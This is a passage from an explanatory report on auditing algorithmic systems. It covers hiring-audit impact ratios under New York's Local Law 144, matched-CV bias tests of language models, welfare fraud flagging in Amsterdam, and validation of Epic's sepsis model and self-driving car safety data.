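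In that second example, the software scores people instead of selecting them, so the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Three of those four men scored above it, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter. The scoring rate is also crude when an employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can pass the median equally often while one of them makes up nearly all of the top 5%.

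Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to remove the 2% exemption because it can exclude the groups most vulnerable to bias. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells these audits. Removing the exemption would bring in more groups but also make the results noisier. The federal guidelines suggest a better approach when numbers are small, looking at results over a longer period. Reporting a confidence interval beside each ratio would also help.

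The city allows audits to pool data from several employers, which gives larger numbers but can hide a disparity completely. Suppose one employer advances 60 of 100 men and 135 of 300 women, while a much more selective employer advances 60 of 300 men and 15 of 100 women. At both, women advance at 0.75 times the men's rate. In the pooled data, 30% of men and 37.5% of women advance, so the audit shows women as the most selected group and gives men a ratio of 0.80. Each employer can rely on this audit as long as it contributed its own data, and neither has to publish its own ratio.

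### What the ratio leaves out

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the impact ratio needs no data on who was qualified. This makes it practical to require, but it also means that a good ratio is no evidence that the software works. An employer who selected people at random would get a ratio close to 1, given enough applicants, without knowing whether they could do the job.

Neither the city's audit nor the four-fifths rule covers disability. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked the same CV lower when disability-related awards were added. Adding a row for disabled applicants to the audit probably wouldn't solve this, because blind applicants and applicants who stammer face different obstacles in a recorded video interview, many people do not disclose a disability, and each group would be small. An auditor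 would learn more by having people with particular disabilities try the software. The city makes employers tell candidates how to request an alternative process if one is available, but employers do not have to offer one.

New York's rules also leave out age. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to go ahead against Workday, which makes screening software. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A New York audit would measure outcomes by race and sex, but not by age.

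The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. If a job advertisement had discouraged half of the 800 women in the first example from applying, and the software still selected 15% of the rest, the ratio would stay at 0.75 while the number of women selected fell from 120 to 60. Under the federal guidelines, discouraging applicants from one group can count as adverse impact even when the selection rates look acceptable. To check for this, an auditor would have to find out who saw the advertisement and who started an application but didn't finish it.

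Some applicants also decline to state their race or sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, notes that auditors are not allowed to fill these gaps with inferred data, so these applicants are left out of the calculation. In the city's first example, they number 250, about 9% of everyone the software assessed. The rule also does not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process, which matters because a manager can still choose unfairly from a fair shortlist. Under the federal guidelines, agencies start with the whole process and usually examine individual steps only if the overall result shows an adverse impact.

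### Auditing against a list of criteria

Some auditors check more than the law requires. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a method they use for Local Law 144 audits at BABL AI, a commercial audit firm. In this method, which they call a criterion audit, an independent auditor decides whether a system meets each item on a published list drawn from a law or standard.

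The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the software works and what it is for. The client, usually a vendor or employer, runs its own bias tests and submits the results with supporting documents. The auditor checks that this evidence is genuine, for example by watching the client redo a calculation. The auditor then publishes a verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion. A certificate records whether the system passed.

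Lam and colleagues use 14 criteria for New York. Eight concern the impact ratio, the choices behind it, such as which data the client used, and whether the differences are statistically significant. The client must justify what it counts as a selection, because two groups could have similar interview rates but very different hiring rates. Three criteria require someone at the company to be accountable for bias and have enough influence to change the product. The last three require a proper risk assessment.

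One of their examples is a good argument for the wider approach. Recruiters may be much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results than on the second. An auditor who knew this from the risk assessment could ask whether the ratio should measure who reaches the first page, a question that might never occur to one who received only a spreadsheet of selections.

The main weakness is that the client does the testing. Lam and colleagues reasonably argue that auditors are more impartial when they check somebody else's tests than their own, but a client could still submit misleading data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino face the same difficulty at Eticas.ai and suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems. That seems worth doing, since a vendor has less to gain from submitting misleading data if it might have to run the software in front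 of a regulator.

None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. Software with a ratio of 0.5 could pass if the client had calculated and disclosed it correctly and met the other criteria. Lam and colleagues trace the problem to the law, which does not require software to pass anything. They also warn about "opinion shopping", in which clients look for the most lenient auditor. An auditor that asks about governance and risk when the law requires only ratios is likely to lose some clients to one that doesn't.

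### Testing language models with matched CVs

Impact ratios compare different people, so a gap may partly reflect different qualifications. Researchers can avoid this by giving a model the same CV under different names. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way, and several teams have recently done the same with large language models.

Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings, with each pair identical except that one name was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. They asked 14 models whether to advance each applicant to a phone screen, "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it advanced only the applicant with the White name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times. The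 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men significantly, and most of the others favoured women.

An ordinary bias audit would probably have missed the first of these gaps. If about half of all applicants got a "yes", a difference of 2.12 percentage points would give an impact ratio of roughly 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. The claim that bias has reversed over time is less certain, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only pre-2024 model tested. The researchers also asked for one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning where they could, so commercial products built on the same models might behave differently. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even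 when the prompt warned against bias.

Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction when they asked models to estimate salaries instead. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as a regular recruiter, the difference was $899.

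Part of this gap came from wording. The researchers used adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions because people often describe men and women this way. When they gave both versions the same descriptions in 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. An employer could therefore have a perfect impact ratio for interviews and still offer women less because of the same software.

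Matched CVs test whether a model ignores characteristics that should not affect its choice. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, also tested whether models pick the better-qualified candidate. They took 186 job descriptions, wrote CVs that met the requirements, and then made better or worse versions by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones. The resulting pairs had a known right answer, which real hiring data rarely provide. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many of the nine models scored below 95%. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often chose one instead of declining to choose.

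The pairs are easier to judge than real applicants, one of whom may have more experience while another has better references. A better CV also does not guarantee a better employee, so Castleman and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient. Still, an employer could run both kinds of test on its own job descriptions before rejecting anyone. It would need to repeat them for each new model and every output it uses, because the direction of bias varied so much between models and questions.

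### When software flags benefit claimants

Welfare agencies use similar software to choose which claims to investigate for fraud or error. Being selected is a disadvantage here, so the impact ratio is misleading. If software flags 20% of one group and 10% of another, the city's formula gives the second group a ratio of 0.5 and makes it look disadvantaged, although it is flagged less often.

An auditor could turn the ratio round, but even equal flag rates can hide unfair treatment of honest claimants, as in this invented example:

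| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, with a real problem | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with a real problem | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no problem | 880 | 880 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.3% |

The software flags 100 people in each group, yet an honest claimant in group B is nearly four times as likely to face an investigation. An investigation can mean handing over bank statements, receiving a home visit or waiting longer for money needed for rent. The main measure should therefore be the false positive rate for each group. Equalising that rate can, however, make flags less reliable for one group than another, for the reasons raised in the COMPAS dispute.

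Agencies mostly investigate the claims they flag, so they seldom know how many problems they missed. This hardly affects the false positive rate, but it makes the false negative rate very uncertain. If anywhere from none to 100 of group B's 900 unflagged claims had a real problem, its false positive rate would be between 8.2% and 9.1%, while its false negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to 83%. Measuring the false negative rate would require investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, which imposes on people nobody suspects. A small sample may be justified, particularly if the agency would otherwise train new software only on cases its staff already found suspicious.

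Investigation results can mislead for the same reason as arrest records, since investigators may look harder at some claimants than at others. They may also record an honest mistake on a form as fraud. The auditor should read a sample of case files before treating the recorded outcomes as true.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made an unusually serious attempt to build a fair version of this software. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it in 2025. The city's system, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged the high-scoring ones for investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the applicant's characteristics, so staff can see what raised a score. The 15 characteristics included previous benefit claims and assets but excluded nationality and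 sex.

Smart Check did not use nationality, but in tests on past cases it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Other characteristics can carry much of the same information. For example, the number of past addresses might indicate that someone moved to the country recently.

The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. A common version of this technique compares how often each combination of group and outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Each case's weight is the expected share divided by the actual share. Suppose half of past cases concern non-Dutch applicants and 40% of all cases involved a real problem. If nationality and problems were unrelated, 20% of cases would involve both. If the actual figure is 25%, each of those cases gets a weight of 0.8, and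 the model learns a weaker link between non-Dutch nationality and real problems.

Reweighting narrowed the gap in tests, and the city ran a live pilot in 2023. In the pilot the bias reversed, and Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

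An auditor who had seen only the tests on past cases might well have approved the reweighted model. Reweighting changes what a model learns from old records, but it can't ensure that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, and correcting a disparity by nationality can create one by sex. Chance may also explain part of the reversal, because a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. Even so, the pilot gave the city good reason to stop. Requirements for welfare software should include a pilot, and the agency should set limits on false positives and a minimum improvement over caseworkers before it begins.

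### A public auditor for government software

The Netherlands also has a public body that audits government algorithms, the Court of Audit, which checks central government on parliament's behalf. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it found that three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from weak control over how the algorithm performed to risks of bias and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely.

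In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) describe the 2024 version of the Court's audit framework, which covers governance and accountability, models and data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. They call it very detailed but would prefer bias to have its own heading, and they note that it does not cover effects on human rights in general. A review of procedures may also fail to show whether software works. Amsterdam had chosen an explainable model for Smart Check, tested for bias and tried to correct it, so such a review would probably have gone well before the pilot showed that the software did not work.

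The Court's next major study of the subject, in 2024, was a survey that counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems. The survey gives parliament a much better idea of how much AI the government uses, but little information about how many people those systems wrongly flag.

A public auditor does have one clear advantage over the New York arrangement, because a ministry that dislikes the Court's conclusions cannot hire a more lenient auditor.

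### Different evidence and different remedies

Audits of hiring and welfare software both test for fairness, but they need different methods. Matched CVs work for hiring because a CV contains everything the screening model needs, and two identical CVs should get the same result. Matched benefit applications could show whether software reacts to a foreign name, but not whether it was right to flag either claim, because that depends on facts missing from the form, such as undeclared income. A welfare auditor therefore needs the results of real investigations, while a hiring auditor needs applicants' race and sex, matched tests and evidence that scores relate to the work.

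Employers and welfare agencies also differ in which errors they can count. Hiring software harms good applicants when it rejects them, but employers cannot count those applicants, so audits have to use selection rates in place of the missing error rate. Investigations usually reveal when welfare software has harmed an honest claimant by flagging them. An agency that reports only flag rates by group therefore leaves out error rates it could calculate.

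If an audit finds bias in hiring software, the employer can switch to an equally valid method with less adverse impact and reconsider rejected applicants while the job is still open. The applicants can also try other employers, although that helps less if those employers use the same software. Benefit claimants have no other agency to go to. They need to know why the software flagged them, to have someone review the decision quickly, and to keep receiving payments in the meantime. If the agency can't lower the false positive rate, it can select claims for investigation at random or leave the choice to caseworkers, as Amsterdam did, though the caseworkers' false positive rate also needs auditing.

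## What must an audit of medical AI show?

Doctors usually learn later whether a patient was ill, so auditors of medical software can count many errors that auditors of hiring software never see. How much each error matters depends on the software's intended use, which covers the condition it is meant to detect, the patients and setting, who reads its output, and what they do next. Regulators require manufacturers to state the intended use, and an auditor should read it before looking at accuracy figures.

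Consider software that looks for hip fractures on X-rays. A hospital could use the same image classifier in three ways:

| Use | What the hospital does with the output | What happens if the software misses a fracture | What the auditor most needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage aid | Moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue | The patient waits longer, but a radiologist still reads the X-ray | How long patients with missed fractures wait |
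| Second reader | Asks the radiologist to look again when the software disagrees | Nothing, if the radiologist saw the fracture | How many fractures radiologists find with and without the software |
| Replacement | Acts on the output without a radiologist | The patient may go home with a broken hip | Whether the software misses more than radiologists do, and in which patients |

A triage aid could miss one fracture in ten and still be useful, as long as the patients whose fractures it missed did not wait much longer than before.

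Software used as a second reader helps only if it catches fractures that the radiologist misses. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 fractures. If they miss the same ten, the software adds nothing, but if their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about one. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) attributes 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, which can happen when a reader doesn't search the whole image or stops after finding one abnormality. Software doesn't make those mistakes, so its errors probably differ from a radiologist's, but the auditor has to measure the overlap. The auditor also has to check that radiologists accept the software's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones.

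AI that replaces a radiologist needs the most evidence. The auditor should compare its miss rate with that of radiologists, but the hospital may not have measured theirs. Liu and colleagues note that few clinical tasks have routine checks on human accuracy, although UK screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease do. A radiologist checking an X-ray for fractures might also notice a bone tumour, which fracture software would ignore.

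Systems built on large language models may start to perform functions outside their intended purpose if they lack active safeguards, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, has been working with developers in this programme to see how well its rules work for AI. One product in the programme turns consultations into notes, and the MHRA wanted to establish when features such as diagnostic coding would make it a tool that influences clinical decisions. An audit of how accurately the product transcribes speech would not measure the quality of those codes.

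### Evidence from past records to patients

Developers usually begin by running the software on records of past cases whose outcomes they know. This is quick, poses no risk to patients and can cover thousands of cases. But *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, warns that the mix of patients and the definition of a case strongly affect the results, and the developer often chooses both.

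Tests at other hospitals show whether the results depend on where the developer got its data. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for software that looks for diabetic eye disease, tested on ten groups of patients. The software caught at least 91.8% of the eyes that needed referral in every group. Its specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%, so it wrongly referred about 8% of the eyes that didn't need referral in one group and 27% in two others. A clinic with few specialists would want to know which rate to expect.

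In a prospective study, researchers follow new patients as they arrive. This can expose problems that don't show up in stored records, because a live system may have to produce a score before a patient's blood test results come back.

Even an accurate warning is useless if the doctor has already started treatment or ignores it. An auditor therefore needs evidence, collected more than once, of what clinicians do with the output. The MHRA found that people may scrutinise a system less as they get used to it being right, so a study of the first month may overstate how many errors staff will catch in the second year.

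The last question is whether patients do better with the software. Earlier warnings of infection might save lives, or might mostly lead to antibiotics for people who don't need them. To find out, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without the software, ideally by assigning them at random. The earlier evidence is still needed, because if a trial finds no benefit, someone has to work out whether the software was inaccurate or the staff ignored it.

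The intended use determines how much of this evidence an auditor should demand. A prospective study that measures waiting times is probably enough for a triage aid when a radiologist still reads every X-ray. If the software replaces the radiologist, the auditor should also demand evidence on patient outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise in time. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

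Researchers usually summarise such a model by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and at an alert threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the condition.

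Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was largely about the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful,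 though he did not think its analysis was wrong. A model can get a good AUC by predicting when doctors will order antibiotics, even if its scores give them no new information.

A model's results at one hospital might not apply at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, reports that the AUC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests. The lowest score is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matches Epic's best figure. Researchers looking for the cause found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

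### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version.

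| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, but the threshold row shows why one hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

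Excluding cases also affects how well the model appears to perform. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. An audit report that gave only the 60% figure would be accurate but misleading.

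The results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. For the table, the researchers counted an alert as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. When they instead judged every score by whether sepsis began within 12 hours, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Counting sepsis at any later point is reasonable for putting patients on a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside immediately needs the 12-hour measure.

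Because the alerts were live, they may have influenced the outcome they were supposed to predict. The study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert might prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited because recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. Epic trained the new version on this same definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), whereas it built the original from billing records. Part of the new version's advantage may therefore come from the study's use of this definition.

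In the cases it caught, the new version typically raised an alert between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. That is enough time to be useful, but the study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died, and Wong and colleagues call for further research on this. Randomised studies are feasible. One of the team, Yasir Tarabichi, was lead author of an earlier randomised study that tested whether a sepsis warning system speeds up antibiotics in the emergency department.

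### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues describe a method for finding how medical software fails. They adapted it from Deborah Raji and colleagues' general framework for internal audits, and illustrate it with an audit of software that detects hip fractures. Either the developer or the hospital can carry out the audit, but Liu and colleagues recommend that the two do it together.

The auditor starts by stating the intended use and impact. For the hip-fracture software, the intended impact included faster admission, faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditor also lists any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.

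Next, the auditor maps how patients and data move through the hospital and lists what could go wrong at each point, using an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. In the example, the auditor scored the severity and frequency of each possible failure from 1 to 4. The top severity score meant the failure could injure or kill someone, and the top frequency score meant it could happen several times a day. The auditor combines the two scores to rank which risks to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined score as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it, because the scoring is subjective.

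The auditor then collects the evidence, including test data, earlier evaluations, records of changes between versions and a description of the training data. The training data itself is a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on it and still perform badly in a hospital. A description of who is missing from that data is often more useful.

Testing is the most important of the steps that come before acting on the results, and the hardest to standardise. The auditor first looks through the software's individual errors for anything they have in common. In the hip-fracture audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared repeatedly among the errors. The auditor then labelled every such case in the data and found that the software was wrong in 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of cases overall.

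An average can hide a failure like this. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 X-rays show abnormal bones, and the software gets 10 of those wrong and 15 of the other 980. Its error rate is 50% on the abnormal bones, about 1.5% on the rest, and 2.5% overall. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect that the software was useless for some of its patients.

Liu and colleagues also recommend choosing some subgroups in advance. Age, sex and ethnicity are the obvious ones, and hospitals usually have the data. Choosing others requires clinical knowledge. For example, an auditor might group patients by type of scanner, or by whether a patient with a collapsed lung already has a chest drain, which a model may learn to spot instead of the disease. Small subgroups produce unreliable figures, and an auditor who checks enough of them will find some bad results by chance. The auditor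 should therefore check a bad subgroup result in a larger sample before relying on it. Adversarial testing goes further by changing the inputs to see what makes the software fail.

Finally, the auditor compares the results with the intended use and recommends what to do. A developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital usually can't retrain the model, but it can add human checks, stop using the software for certain patients or withdraw it. For the hip-fracture software, one option was to exclude patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Excluding patients only works if staff can identify them before the software reads the X-ray. It could also leave some groups with worse care, so the hospital should check how long the excluded patients wait. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance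 below which the hospital immediately switches off the software.

The method is convincing in theory, but the worked example comes from one of the people who proposed it. This is common in the field. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself. Healthcare was the most common application, but nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an auditing approach instead of applying an existing one. Nobody yet knows how often two hospitals using this method would find the same faults.

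### When the software changes after approval

An audit's conclusion applies only to the version tested, so a hospital that checked Epic's original model in 2021 learned little about its successor. The four health systems in the 2026 study had each fine-tuned the new version on their own records, so each was running a different model under the same name. An audit report should therefore record the version, the threshold and any local training, and state which changes would invalidate its conclusion.

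Regulators must decide which updates to a medical AI product need fresh approval. If every update needs it, manufacturers may put off fixing known faults, but without any further review a product can gradually turn into one that nobody outside the company has assessed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, test and release them, and what effects the changes could have. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical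 Devices*, 2025). The FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

For the hip-fracture software, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on images from new X-ray machines. It could require each new version to find at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images, with a separate minimum for patients with abnormal bones. The plan would not cover using the software on children.

The FDA reviews the plan in advance, but the manufacturer runs the later tests. A hospital's auditor should ask for the test results for the installed version and check which version the manufacturer compared it with. If the rule allows each update to find a share of fractures up to one percentage point lower than the previous version did, five updates could reduce that share from 95% to 90%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally approved would prevent this.

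Experts at a workshop held by the UK regulator, the MHRA, in February 2026 agreed that small changes can add up, but were unsure when the total should trigger a new assessment. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not official policy. They thought that extending software from adults to children, or from professionals to the public, would probably count as a significant change. Many thought that reducing human oversight would too, even if the model stayed the same. They also thought a change control plan should exclude any change that the manufacturer can't adequately monitor.

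The UK has not yet written these plans into its device regulations, although the MHRA supports them and agreed guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada. For now, manufacturers cannot release a significant change until the approved body overseeing their product ratifies it, according to the NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*. This may soon change. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended a new framework that includes continuous monitoring of devices in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but still has to carry them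 out.

Under EU medical-device law, changes that could affect a device's safety or performance already need approval from the body that certified it. The AI Act, whose duties for such products begin in 2028, has a provision similar to the FDA's approach. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

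Change control plans cover only the changes a manufacturer makes, so the hospital has to watch for changes in its own scanners, patients and working habits.

### Can small hospitals test their own software?

Wong and colleagues want every hospital that adopts the sepsis model to validate it locally, but many small hospitals would struggle because they see too few sepsis cases. Suppose a hospital has 6,000 visits a year and 2.2% of them involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth. If the model catches about 60% of cases, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 sepsis cases, or around eight months of visits. Measuring it to within 5 points takes nearly three years. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, even the rougher estimate would take about seven years, which is longer than the four years Epic took to replace its original model.

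Liu and colleagues say that an audit needs a mix of clinical and computing skills that standard medical training does not provide, and that the UK and Australia have too few suitably trained clinicians.

The 2026 study does not show that small hospitals have less need of local tests. The model did better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large specialist centres. But four health systems are too few to show that it works well in small hospitals generally, and the right alert threshold still varied.

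A small hospital doesn't have to do all the work itself. Liu and colleagues want developers to give hospitals a way to run their own cases through the software and see the results. Hospitals can also work in groups. In the 2026 study, each health system analysed its own data and shared only the results, so no patient records left the site. A network of small hospitals could do the same with one team of statisticians. The network should report each hospital's results as well as the combined results.

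A single hospital can also do some checks itself. Before launch, it could run the software with the scores hidden from staff and count how many alerts they would have received. It could then review the records of the first 100 patients flagged. At MetroHealth's alert rate, a hospital with 6,000 visits a year would flag 100 patients in about four months. If 20 of the 100 had sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct alerts would run from about 13% to 29%. The hospital could then judge whether the workload was tolerable, but it would not know how many cases the software missed.

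The objection therefore holds against a rule requiring every hospital to measure every error rate for every patient group. It is much weaker against a rule requiring the developer or a network to supply those rates from similar hospitals, and each hospital to set its own threshold, review a sample of alerts and know which version it is running. A hospital that can't do even its part of this should probably not rely on the software for decisions that nobody else checks.

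## How can an audit establish that a self-driving car is safe enough?

A small hospital may need months to collect enough sepsis cases to measure how many its software misses. Collecting enough data is even harder for makers of self-driving cars, because fatal crashes are so rare that a car can drive millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

### How many miles without a death?

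Suppose a car has a constant risk, r, of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To rule out a given risk with 95% confidence, an auditor needs enough miles that a car with that risk would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a death, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

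In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human benchmark, and self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they meet it. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

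A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers has a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would still fail about a quarter of the time. One death doesn't prove that the car is more dangerous than human drivers, but it raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles.

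The mileage required also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The figure of 1.09 includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between fatalities, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. To show that a car matches those drivers, an auditor would need about 600 million miles without a death.

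### What the crash record shows so far

These distances are no longer out of reach. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
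| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. But Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The table is therefore strong evidence about serious crashes but much weaker evidence about fatal ones.

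The crash rates for human drivers depend on some judgement. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The comparison covers only surface streets in places with little snow, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on motorways or in snowy winters.

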